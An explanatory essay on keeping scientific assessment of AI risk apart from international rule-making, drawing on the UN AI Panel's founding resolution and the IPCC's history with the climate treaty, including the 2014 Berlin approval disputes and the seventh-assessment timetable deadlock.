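# Separating scientific assessment of AI risk from international rule-making

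## What is being separated, and why it is disputed

Governments negotiating international rules on a technology need an agreed account of what it can do and what harm it may cause. Producing that account is scientific assessment, which can be kept separate from rule-making, the negotiation of commitments. For climate change, states gave the two jobs to different bodies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews the science, and the parties to a UN treaty negotiate the response. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a similar pair for AI. Its resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up a scientific panel of 40 experts (the UN Panel) and a yearly meeting on AI governance called the Global Dialogue. While negotiating the resolution, states disagreed about how independent the experts should be from governments,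 and the same dispute has recurred throughout the history of environmental assessment.

### The two jobs

An assessment is a structured expert review of existing research, written to inform decisions. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, use a slightly wider definition, "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" that are made public in a form meant to be useful to decision makers. By "formal" they mean that an outsider can tell who took part, who issued the result and what it was. Because an assessment must be public, the private advice a minister gets from a science adviser does not count. Their definition also allows for new research. The UN Panel's mandate does not mention new research, and gives the Panel the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

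Rule-making is the negotiation and adoption of treaties, standards or other commitments by states. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, acknowledges that there is no internationally agreed definition. Its own working definition is broader, covering everything from the design of an instrument to its enforcement, and includes declarations, model laws and technical standards, even those written by private bodies. The UN still does little rule-making on AI. Its Global Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and exists for discussion. The closest it comes to making rules is that the co-chairs of the 2027 session are to seek "common understandings" on priority areas through talks between governments.

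One reason for states to separate scientific assessment from rule-making is that scientists have established methods for deciding what the evidence shows, such as peer review and replication, but nobody has an accepted procedure for deciding how much to spend on safety. The National Academies' *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process*, a US review of assessments of global environmental change, found that reports on how the natural world works have often won acceptance, but reports on impacts, which have to weigh some people's losses against other people's gains, have done much worse.

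Another reason for the separation is that governments distrust each other. Clark and colleagues describe a view in international relations that states discount foreign science because they see it as a rival's attempt to manipulate them. A report by experts from many countries who answer to none of them should be harder to dismiss as manipulation. The separation also benefits both scientists and politicians. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) observe in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that scientists defend the line between science and politics to keep their work believable, and that politicians defend it to protect their claim to represent the public.

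The UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, founded in 1955, separates scientific assessment from rule-making unusually plainly. Its experts estimate exposures and risks but set no safety standards. Other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use the estimates to shape their own standards. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits this arrangement with nearly seven decades of scientific authority and concludes that separating assessment from regulation "consistently enhances credibility". That goes further than its evidence, which consists of short institutional histories and includes no measure of credibility, and the lead author heads AI policy at a UN office. The brief also acknowledges that UNSCEAR depends on others to act on its findings and that its mandate keeps it away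 from economic effects and policy options.

### Relevant but not prescriptive

Many assessment bodies work under a rule that they may describe options and their consequences but may not tell governments which to choose. The IPCC (2010) says it aims to provide "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" information, and resolution 79/325 calls for almost the same in the UN Panel's annual report.

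Suppose an AI model has a filter that blocks requests for help with making a weapon. "This filter fails in Y% of tests" is a finding, and someone who doubts it can rerun the tests or object that the testers picked easy ones. "States should require this filter" is a prescription, which testing alone cannot justify because it also depends on what the extra safety is worth and who should pay for it.

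"Requiring X would cut risk at cost Z" lies between scientific assessment and rule-making. It is worded as a forecast and doesn't tell anyone to do anything. But to estimate Z, the writers had to decide whether to count only the developer's engineering expenses or also the time lost by biologists whose legitimate questions a required filter would refuse. To quantify the risk, they had to decide how a small chance of catastrophe compares with a steady run of lesser harms. They also chose which safeguard to evaluate, and a government that sees estimates for only one option may well adopt it. According to the National Academies, methods for adding up gains and losses across different groups need weights, those weights are value judgements, and participants in an assessment that depends on broad consensus will struggle to agree on them.

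The rule allows sentences of this middle kind. Under the principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted for its own work, reports should be "neutral with respect to policy" but may deal with factors "relevant to the application of particular policies". The rule forbids only advice to adopt a costed option. People can still disagree about whether a given sentence gives such advice, and a government that dislikes a policy has a motive to say that it does. Plain findings can be disputed too. As the National Academies note, people in environmental disputes commonly present a disagreement about values as a disagreement about facts, so an opponent of requiring X may challenge the Y% when the real objection is to the requirement.

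### Five points of contact

Arrangements that stop governments, companies or other interested parties from shaping an assessment's findings are a form of insulation. It comes in parts, because governments can touch an assessment in five places:

1. who frames the questions;
2. who chooses the authors;
3. who approves the text;
4. whether the text may recommend;
5. how and when the results reach negotiators.

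Research on environmental assessments identifies much the same points. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues single out the rules on participation, framing, and scope and content as the means by which an assessment can win acceptance from its different audiences.

Whoever frames the questions limits what the report can find. A ministry worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks will learn little from a report on employment, however good. Resolution 79/325 confines the UN Panel to the non-military domain, so the Panel's reports cannot cover autonomous weapons, however dangerous its experts think those weapons are. The National Academies want the bodies that commission an assessment to help set its goals and scope, since those bodies know what they need to decide. This becomes a problem when outsiders come to believe that the commissioning body also controls the rest of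 the process.

The choice of authors matters because most readers cannot check the science themselves and instead judge it by who did it. Experts represent governments on some bodies and serve as individuals on others. UNSCEAR has 31 designated member states, which each nominate experts. For the UN Panel, the Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them to serve in their personal capacity.

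Approving a text is a much stronger power than commenting on it, because authors can decline to act on a comment, but a government can withhold its approval until the wording changes. IPCC member governments approve line by line the Summary for Policymakers, the short document at the front of each report. The National Academies consider it critical that experts keep a veto over the scientific content of any draft that governments review.

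Scientific bodies differ widely in how much policy advice they give. Clark and colleagues mention standing scientific committees that recommend catch quotas to the parties to fisheries agreements, which is about as prescriptive as an assessor can be without making the rule. UNSCEAR, at the other extreme, does not address policy options at all.

Findings can also arrive too late, after negotiators have reached an agreement, or too early, before any of them care about the problem. The UN Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs may also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year on the Panel's work and hear members' views.

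Most bodies are separate at some of these points and joined at others. Governments have the final say over the wording of the IPCC's summaries, but the summaries are not allowed to tell governments what to do. The UN Panel's full name begins with "Independent", and resolution 79/325 contains no step at which governments approve the Panel's text. But governments appoint its members, set the limits of its subject, and make up much of the audience it reports to. Calling either body "independent" or "political" therefore conveys very little unless one specifies the point of contact.

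### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Separation is meant to help ensure that governments believe the assessment and use it. The usual terms for judging this come from Cash and colleagues, a group of environmental policy researchers, who argue that users look for credibility, salience and legitimacy. An assessment is credible if the user finds it scientifically sound. It is salient, or "relevant" in other writers' terms, if it bears on a decision the user faces, in time to affect it. It is legitimate if the user thinks the process was fair and took different interests and views into account. A government in a developing country might accept every number in a report on AI risk and find the subject pressing, but still set the report aside because nobody from its region had a say in what it covered. Developing-country participants made a similar complaint about the early IPCC.

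All three are judgements that people make about an assessment, so governments can disagree about whether the same report is credible. According to Cash and colleagues, each also works as a threshold, so an assessment that an audience rates too low on any one of the three is likely to fail with that audience, however highly it rates the other two.

A measure that improves an assessment's credibility, relevance or fairness can weaken another of these qualities. If governments help to frame the questions, the answers are more likely to fit their decisions, but other readers may suspect that politics has influenced the science. If the scientists exclude outsiders to protect their credibility, they lose sight of what negotiators need to know, and those excluded may call the process unfair. Including more participants to make the process fairer can make the question too vague to inform anyone's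 decision. Some measures can improve all three qualities. For example, adding scientists from developing countries to an assessment dominated by rich countries can supply missing knowledge, prompt better questions and make the process fairer.

Giving timely answers can also conflict with checking them thoroughly. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) found this conflict repeatedly in two workshops and eight interviews with scientists and policymakers who worked on biodiversity. The conflict is more acute for AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that the UN Panel must report every year, while an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, which leaves time for extensive review.

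The evidence behind the three terms is real but limited. Cash and colleagues drew on case studies of groundwater, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and water managers decided what they wanted to know about a shrinking aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal and university scientists then built the model and relied on peer review to establish its credibility. A local official and an agricultural adviser, each answerable to several of the parties, carried messages between the two groups. Several water districts in Texas lacked such ties, and by the late 1990s they saw a need to limit pumping but did not have the figures to persuade their constituents. The Nebraska arrangement brought users and scientists together to frame the questions but kept the checking of the science separate, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes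 to combine the two approaches. However, these were neighbours managing a shared water supply, not rival states, and the districts may have differed in other ways that mattered. Clark and colleagues say they meant their later book of cases to explore propositions, not to test hypotheses.

Critics dispute the concepts themselves. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) call them "hazy" in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, which draws on more than seventy interviews in urban water management, presents the three concepts as a scientist's idea of what policymakers want. The interviews pointed instead to applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Applicability and timing look a good deal like salience, though, so the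 criticism only partly succeeds. The terms remain in use, and in *Quality Management in Science Advice*, Buntfuß and König (2026) apply them to the Austrian advisory council where they work, as a guide to what to look for rather than as a scale. The terms can help explain why a particular government rejected a particular report, but they don't provide a way to score and rank institutions.

People disagree about whether governments should help write scientific assessments of AI risk. Opponents argue that nobody will trust findings that the negotiating parties helped shape. Supporters argue that governments will not act on findings they had no say in.

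## How the climate panel and the climate treaty divide the work

Before the IPCC existed, international advice on climate change came from scientists who spoke only for themselves. In 1985 some of them met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that the first half of the 21st century would bring greater warming than any in human history. The meeting's sponsors were two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), and an international council of scientific unions. In 1986 the sponsors set up a six-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which had almost no contact with governments and achieved little. According to *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), the group had no money, no specific mandate and no duty to report to any government, and one observer compared its members to private consultants to the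 heads of the three sponsors. Lack of money may have hurt the group as much as isolation did, so its failure is only weak evidence against independent panels.

The IPCC came out of a disagreement inside the US government. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted a climate treaty and wrote to the US Secretary of State to press for action. The Department of Energy replied that the Villach report could not justify a treaty because government officials had not prepared the report. Agrawala suspects that the department also resented competition with its own assessment. The White House thought the evidence was too weak to justify expensive measures. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first. An assessment run by governments gave the Department of Energy official experts, the White House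 a delay, and the other two agencies a step towards a treaty.

WMO and UNEP took up the American proposal, and the IPCC first met in November 1988. Its members are states, not scientists. Skodvin notes in *Origin and Design* that no large scientific assessment had worked that way before. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the first chair, had an argument for it that did not come from the US government. He told a sceptical colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part.

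### Why the negotiation moved elsewhere

At first the IPCC had both jobs, assessing the science and advising on a possible treaty. In resolution 43/53, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), the UN General Assembly asked for "a comprehensive review and recommendations", to be produced through the IPCC. The review was to cover climate science and the effects of warming, as well as possible response strategies, existing legal instruments and "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate".

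The IPCC divided this work among three working groups. Working Group I, under a British chair, covered the physical science, and Working Group II, under a Soviet chair, covered the impacts. Working Group III, chaired by a US State Department official, covered response strategies and legal questions. Lawyers and negotiators dominated Working Group III, and the IPCC's leadership did not require peer review of its chapters because the standards of a scientific journal could not realistically apply to such a group. Skodvin adds that the United States reportedly used the chair to promote its domestic efforts and to argue that further action was not urgent.

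There are two explanations for why this arrangement lasted only two years. Bolin (2004), in *Key issues during the first decade of IPCC Activities*, gives a scientist's explanation. Working Group I's report was widely accepted, but Working Group III suffered because it handled technical information and political judgements at the same time, and this experience "called for a clear separation". Agrawala gives a political explanation. Only 14 non-OECD countries attended the IPCC's first plenary, its meeting of all member states. Brazil and Mexico distrusted a body dominated by rich countries, and they saw climate change as a question of development, not just a technical one. Tolba hoped to prepare the treaty in a small task force of officials and experts, as he had for the ozone layer. Brazil and Mexico wanted the General Assembly to take charge instead, and the United States eventually backed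 them.

The political explanation fits the events better. In a UN General Assembly resolution of December 1989, states had already complained that developing countries' participation in the IPCC "remains limited". The governments that forced the move a year later wanted a fair hearing in the negotiation. The move also protected the science, which the scientists welcomed. In the previous section's terms, states separated the two jobs mainly for legitimacy, and credibility was a further gain.

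On 21 December 1990 the General Assembly created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee and opened it to every UN member. The same resolution, 45/212, gave the IPCC the narrower task of responding to the negotiators' requests for "objective scientific and technical advice". The committee held five sessions between February 1991 and May 1992, with more than 150 states taking part, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Establishment of the INC/FCCC*. Bolin attended all five sessions to keep delegates up to date on the science. States signed the resulting treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), at the Rio summit in June 1992.

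The two years of mixed work had some value. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiating committee, told Agrawala that Working Group III's first attempt at the elements of a treaty saved the negotiators from starting from scratch. Skodvin suggests that the group also served as a buffer, where governments could argue about policy while the rest of the IPCC was especially vulnerable to political pressure. Ripert, who was not a neutral witness because he had chaired one of the IPCC's own committees, believed that states would "definitely not" have agreed to the convention without the IPCC.

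Governments kept control over the IPCC's reports after the treaty negotiations moved elsewhere. In June 1993, a year after Rio, the IPCC wrote into its rules that every report would have a Summary for Policymakers, which governments would approve line by line. Agrawala points out that the case for this control had just weakened, because the IPCC was no longer the place to debate policy and governments hardly needed to vote on science that their own experts had helped to write and review. But Agrawala also thought it unrealistic to take away a power that governments had grown used to, and saw a good use for the plenary. It was the only place where many developing countries could publicly ask the authors what had become of their experts' comments.

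### How "not prescriptive" became doctrine

The IPCC's rule against prescribing policy grew out of the division of labour, not from its founders, who could hardly have laid it down while the General Assembly was asking for recommendations. Once another body was drafting the treaty, the IPCC could stop giving explicit advice. By 1995, Working Group III's report on "Response Strategies" had given way to one on the "Economic and Social Dimensions of Climate Change". Mahony argues in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that the creation of the negotiating committee strengthened the IPCC's idea of itself as a scientific body.

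The wording came later than the practice. The 1998 principles refer to neutrality but not to prescription, and the IPCC still described its mandate in the same words in 2008. By then its leaders were already using the better-known phrase. Robert Watson, who chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002, wrote in an essay published with Bolin's that being "policy-relevant, but not policy-prescriptive" was part of the organisation's strength. By 2013 the IPCC was combining the two formulas, calling its work policy-relevant, policy-neutral and "never policy-prescriptive". Mahony thinks that no wording can settle where relevance ends and prescription begins, and that authors and governments have to work it out again as the politics change.

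### One report, from outline to approval

A full assessment consists of one report from each working group and a Synthesis Report that draws them together. Livingston's *Reports* dates the sixth cycle, the latest to be completed, from 2014 to 2023. That cycle also produced three special reports on narrower subjects. Working Group I's volume grew from about 400 pages in 1990 to more than 1,500 in 2021. The fifth cycle, which ended in 2014, involved more than 830 lead authors and review editors, over 1,000 further contributors, and about 2,000 expert reviewers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*. The reviewers sent in over 140,000 comments, or roughly 70 each.

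Under the written procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report starts with a scoping meeting that drafts its outline. Governments and observer organisations nominate participants, and the Bureau selects them. The Bureau is the group of scientists whom member governments elect at the start of each cycle to lead the work. The plenary of member governments then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments can therefore add or remove topics, but they cannot specify what the authors will find.

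Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the Bureau of the relevant working group selects them. The Bureau may also choose experts whom nobody nominated if their publications qualify them. It must aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of new and experienced authors. Each group of authors should normally include at least two people from developing countries. Governments receive a report on how the Bureau made its selection and can give the Bureau "general guidance", but the procedures don't provide for a vote on individual authors.

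Governments also have a less visible influence at this stage, through funding. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, lead each working group with help from a small technical support unit. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a study written for the designers of a panel on antimicrobial resistance, explains that the developed country's government pays for the unit. In the past, nearly all the unit's staff worked at that country's co-chair's institution, whose scientific outlook and research contacts came to dominate the report. The IPCC does not pay its report authors, and this favours people whose employers can spare them.

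IPCC authors write a first draft from the published literature, and outside experts review it. Governments receive this draft for information only. Both governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft. The IPCC (2024) requires lead authors to take account of comments from both groups, but the authors do not have to accept them. Two to four review editors normally oversee each chapter. After the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so there is a public record of any government objection that an author ignored.

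Agrawala, who worked for Working Group II in the mid-1990s, found two weaknesses in the review system. Authors with strong opinions could disregard critics, because nobody could do more than try to persuade them. But reviewers who agreed with a passage rarely said so, and a few objectors could get it changed. US industry groups submitted identical comments through individual experts, lobbying organisations and the US government's official review, which made a minority opinion look more widely held than it was. The published replies now make it easier to catch an author ignoring critics, but they do less to correct the bias towards objectors.

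Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers, then meet to approve it line by line, usually over five days. The co-chairs preside, and the summary's authors attend to answer delegates. Delegates object that a sentence is unclear, is too certain or not certain enough, or prescribes a policy. Of the IPCC's 195 member governments, about 120 attend these meetings and about 40 take an active part, according to Hughes and colleagues. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active. Environmental and industry groups could also intervene until 1995, when the IPCC restricted this after an American industry group appeared to be helping Saudi Arabia and Kuwait slow down a session.

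At that session, in Madrid, delegates spent hours on a single sentence about human influence on the climate. The National Center for Science Education describes them choosing between the "weight", the "preponderance" and the "balance" of evidence. They also debated whether the evidence demonstrated, indicated or suggested such an influence, and which adjective should describe the influence. Saudi Arabia secured the weakest noun, and the final text held that the "balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence". Agrawala found that the sentence still came to define the whole assessment, and the chief US negotiator used it to argue for a binding treaty. Governments that have bargained over a sentence cannot easily disown it afterwards, which is the main purpose of line-by-line approval.

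Bolin's account of the same assessment shows that the governments' power was limited to the summaries. The authors had written 52 chapters, some 2,500 pages in all, which came out under their own names. Delegates argued over which conclusions to include in summaries of about ten pages each, and how to word them, but did not rule on whether the chapters were right. This is still a considerable power, because a summary can mislead through selection even if every sentence is true. Agrawala gives the example of emissions. Developing countries want the summary to stress that industrialised countries produced most past emissions, while industrialised countries want it to stress that developing countries will produce most future ones. The science supports both statements but cannot determine which should come first.

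**Accepting the chapters.** The procedures use three terms for governments' consent. *Approval* applies to the summary and means that governments discuss the text in detail and agree on it line by line. *Adoption* applies to the longer part of the Synthesis Report and goes section by section. *Acceptance* applies to the chapters and means that governments have not gone through the text line by line but regard it as "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter". Governments can block a report but cannot use acceptance to rewrite a paragraph. They blocked one in July 1995 after economists in Working Group III valued a life in rich countries at ten times a life in poor countries. The authors also write a separate technical summary, which governments accept with the chapters.

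### Who can refuse

The authors' right of refusal rests on this difference between the summary and the chapters. Livingston describes the summary as a text on which the Panel and the report's authors agree. If a delegate proposes a sentence that the chapters do not support, the authors can decline it. But if a government will not accept a well-supported finding, the authors cannot insist on including it and can only offer other wording or drop the sentence. If they drop it, the finding appears only in the chapters, which fewer ministers read. The arrangement therefore protects readers of the summary against false statements much better than against omissions.

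The IPCC's principles give no single government a veto. They require the panel to use "all best endeavours to reach consensus" and, if that fails, to explain the differing views and record them on request. Hughes and colleagues find that in practice the search for consensus obliges a session to accommodate every strongly held objection that a government voices. Agrawala proposed in 1997 that a large majority be able to approve a summary, so that one or two governments could no longer hold up the rest.

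Some of the IPCC veterans and researchers whom Hughes and colleagues consulted went further, and thought a new panel could do without line-by-line approval because governments that have approved the outline and reviewed the drafts already have a stake in the result. This argument has some merit, since reviewing a draft forces a ministry to read the science, find out which of its departments care about it and form a position, all before the approval session begins. But only 14 people took part in the study, and none of them could point to an IPCC report published without approval, so nobody knows how governments would have treated one. Approval may add little to the commitment that review creates, or it may be what makes governments take the review seriously.

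### How the findings reach negotiators

The 1992 convention recognised the IPCC as a partner but did not make it part of the treaty. The convention has its own body for receiving science, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), which prepares scientific matters for the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's decision-making meeting. Bolin thought this "an excellent solution", because the IPCC could continue with assessment while SBSTA prepared the political handling of the results. SBSTA also requests reports from the IPCC. It commissioned a special report on land use and forestry, which the IPCC delivered in 2000, when parties were arguing over how much credit the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 should give countries for carbon stored in trees and soil.

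The leaders of the two organisations also talk to each other directly. In March 1993 Bolin proposed to the chair of the negotiating committee that the two sides stay in regular contact, and a joint working party of senior officers from both first met that November. It continued as the Joint Working Group once the convention's permanent bodies took over from the committee. Its members have discussed what information the negotiators need and when they need it. They have also discussed technical questions, such as which country should be responsible for emissions from fuel sold to international ships and aircraft.

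The group was partly meant to address complaints that IPCC reports came too late, and the IPCC developed quicker products for the same reason. A special report takes one or two years. A technical paper takes about six months. It contains only material from reports that governments have already passed, so it needs no line-by-line approval, and the Bureau acts as its editorial board. The first four technical papers appeared in 1997, in time for the convention's bodies to use them that year.

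Assessment and rule-making are most closely linked in measurement. The convention obliges parties to publish inventories of their emissions and to use comparable methods. The IPCC was already developing such methods with the OECD and offered them to the negotiators, who accepted. These methods became the internationally agreed basis for developed countries' reports. Scientists supplied methods that the treaty relies on without breaking the rule against prescription, because a method for counting emissions does not determine how much a country should emit.

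Experts and delegates have also met in organised discussions. The largest, the Structured Expert Dialogue, ran under the convention from 2013 to 2015 and considered whether the goal of limiting warming to 2°C was adequate. Delegates wanted to know how much safer 1.5°C would be. According to Livingston, the IPCC's speakers often had to answer that the research did not yet allow a comparison, particularly of impacts. Delegates learned this sooner than they could have from a written report. The parties did not have to wait for an answer before acting, and in 2015 they put 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement as a target to aspire to. They also asked the IPCC for a special report on it, which appeared in 2018.

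The Paris Agreement added a formal channel for IPCC reports. Every five years the parties take stock of their collective progress, and they use the reports as the "best available science". Hughes and colleagues regard this as the first time the treaty has given the reports such a function. The first stocktake ended in 2023.

### The IPCC at the five points of contact

Governments and experts both help frame the questions, but governments have the final word because the plenary decides the outline. For the 2001 synthesis report, governments also helped write nine policy questions for the authors to answer, although Mahony notes that only a few governments took part. Governments influence the choice of authors mostly indirectly, by nominating candidates and electing the Bureau, which makes the selection. They have the most control over the text of the summary and much less over the chapters.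 No one may add recommendations, including governments that would welcome one.

The results then go to a separate body with its own mandate, secretariat and timetable, but many of the people are the same. Officials who approve summaries for their governments also negotiate under the convention, and some members of the Bureau have served as treaty delegates. In the approval sessions that Hughes observed, countries worked in coalitions much like the blocs in the climate talks. The IPCC's procedures reflect this overlap by advising the co-chairs not to schedule government reviews during the convention's meetings.

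## Where the climate division has come under strain

In April 2014, an IPCC summary lost several findings because some IPCC delegates were also treaty negotiators. Delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of Working Group III's report on mitigation (reducing emissions). The parties to the climate convention were due to conclude a new agreement in Paris the following year, and many delegates read the draft with that in mind.

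### The figures governments removed in Berlin

The disputed charts divided countries into four World Bank income groups and showed how much each group emitted and how fast its emissions were growing. Treaty negotiators were used to a simpler division between developed countries, which carry the heavier obligations, and developing ones. The four groups put Saudi Arabia alongside the United States and separated China and Brazil from the poorest countries. The charts also showed rapid recent growth in emissions from upper-middle-income countries. Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that objected, according to Howard's *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (2014).

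The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) gives both sides of the dispute over grouping countries by income. The assessment authors told delegates that researchers widely used income to group countries, and that it determined emissions more than any other indicator they had assessed. Opponents replied that income did not "capture history", meaning the emissions that rich countries had built up over two centuries, and that sorting countries by income at one point in time would bias the results. The second objection has some merit, since some countries changed groups during the period and others did not. But a split between developed and developing countries would have hidden the poorest ones, whose emissions had stayed low. The opponents also said openly that the issue was political, because negotiators would draw on the summary in the treaty talks.

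After three days the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section, except in a footnote on method, but several countries refused. On the Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist and one of the group's three co-chairs, proposed deleting the material. Governments removed four charts, three by income group and one by region, along with the related text. One of the charts compared the emissions produced inside each group's borders with those caused by what its people consumed, so the summary also lost its information on trade. Some delegates wanted the summary at least to direct readers to the relevant chapters. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed this, and governments deleted those references too, though all the material stayed in the chapters and the technical summary.

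Objectors did not win every argument that week. Saudi Arabia tried to remove "fossil fuels" from a sentence that blamed them for 80% of the growth in emissions since 2000. The IPCC's chair warned against suppressing facts, and Belgium reminded delegates that they were there to make a summary "for, not by, policymakers". The approved sentence attributes about 78% of the growth since 1970, and a similar share for the last decade, to fossil fuels and industrial processes. Several developing countries also called it prescriptive to say that ambitious scenarios involve cutting emissions by 40–70% by 2050, but the numbers stayed. In both cases new wording or added context could satisfy the objectors. The income charts also had many defenders, but rewording could not resolve that dispute because the objectors opposed the grouping itself.

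A separate section on international cooperation fared worse. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had led the drafting. His *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) describes how a small group of delegates and authors took up the section at about eleven on the last night, with two hours to produce an acceptable text. The group deleted almost 75% of it. Several of the delegates, perhaps most, introduced themselves as treaty negotiators, and the text reviewed research on the negotiations they were conducting. Stavins called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". He blamed the process rather than any country, since nearly all the delegates, from both rich and poor countries, behaved the same way.

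Stavins was defending his own text, but the three co-chairs did not dispute the facts. Their reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), says that findings were deleted because governments were unlikely to approve them all. It stresses that the authors agreed to the final text and that the chapters were unaffected. The authors' agreement is a weak defence of the deletions, because their only alternative was to have no text at all, but it does support the narrower claim that what remained was scientifically sound.

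Other authors defended the governments' role. In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) argued that more insulation from governments would make the summary less relevant to policy. In their view, approval gives governments part ownership of the text, which no ordinary technical report can offer. Victor, a political scientist and another lead author, thought diplomats should ideally be kept more separate from scientists, but could not imagine governments agreeing to it. In *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*, Pidcock (2014) quotes his complaint that a few countries can block findings that many scientists have spent years checking.

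The events in Berlin give the ownership argument some support, since negotiators would hardly have fought until three in the morning over a text they could later ignore. But approval committed governments, at most, to the findings that remained after the week's negotiations, and it did not stop them from distancing themselves from the report. Raman (2014), in *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report*, records that Bolivia joined in approving the summary while objecting that the IPCC put economic rationality above other human values. Saudi Arabia, supported by ten other countries, declared that it would not consider itself bound by the income groups in the chapters.

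### The 1.5°C report and the word "welcome"

The special report that the Paris conference requested in 2015 tested what happens when treaty parties set the scientific question themselves. Mahony counts it among the reports that policymakers most directly commissioned and framed. Ninety-one authors from 40 countries wrote it, drawing on more than 6,000 sources, and governments approved its summary in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018. The report found that limiting warming to 1.5°C was still possible but would require rapid and far-reaching changes. In scenarios that met the limit with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

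Svante Bodin, a meteorologist who worked on climate diplomacy for the Swedish environment ministry, and Örjan Gustafsson, a professor at Stockholm University, judge the report "arguably the single most relevant and impactful output of the panel". They credit its success to the diplomats' request for it. The report also gave national governments a date to plan around. In the week after its publication, UK ministers asked their statutory climate advisers to reconsider the country's 2050 target, and Parliament adopted net zero the following June.

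Two months after Incheon, the parties to the convention met in Katowice, Poland, where SBSTA, the treaty's body for receiving science, had to decide how to respond to the report. Most countries wanted to "welcome" it. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. The US delegation said that welcoming the report would imply endorsing it, and that the United States had not endorsed its findings. SBSTA works by consensus, so it could adopt neither word and ended its session without a conclusion on the report. The full conference later adopted a sentence that welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it, but took no position on its findings.

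This is a problem for the ownership argument. The four governments had let the IPCC approve the summary by consensus in Incheon, but approval committed them to very little if they could decline to welcome the same report eight weeks later. The quarrel also showed an advantage of having two bodies. The text was already final and public when delegates in Katowice argued over the verb, so they could not change it. If one body had both assessed the science and negotiated the response, the four governments might have used their objections to bargain over the findings.

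### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

Governments can also control when a report appears, and so influence what negotiators learn. The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023. More than three years later, its member governments still have not agreed when to publish the three working group reports, though the authors have been drafting them. In each earlier cycle, governments settled the dates within two years, according to a *Q&A* by the climate news site Carbon Brief on how the dispute arose.

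The dispute is about whether to finish all three reports in time for the second global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The stocktake ends in November 2028 at the COP33 climate conference. In January 2024 most governments supported finishing in time. A few objected strongly, and someone who attended the meeting told Carbon Brief that most of the resistance came from Saudi Arabia, China and India. Governments failed to resolve the matter at five more meetings, the last of them in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026) reports that India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were by then among the loudest supporters of a later date.

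Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the possible timetables to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the approval dates for each.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Finished before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | First two |
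| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | First only |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

The mitigation report comes last in every option. It is also the report that deals most directly with what governments should expect of each other, and the one they fought over in Berlin.

Supporters of a slower timetable say a fast one is unfair. Ministries in poorer countries would have to review several long drafts at once. An earlier cut-off date for published research would exclude more work by scientists in developing countries, who face greater obstacles to publishing in journals. Saudi Arabia adds that the IPCC's mandate is broader than supplying the stocktake. Bomzan, who writes for a network of campaigners from developing countries, reports the objection that fitting the assessment to the treaty's calendar would politicise the science.

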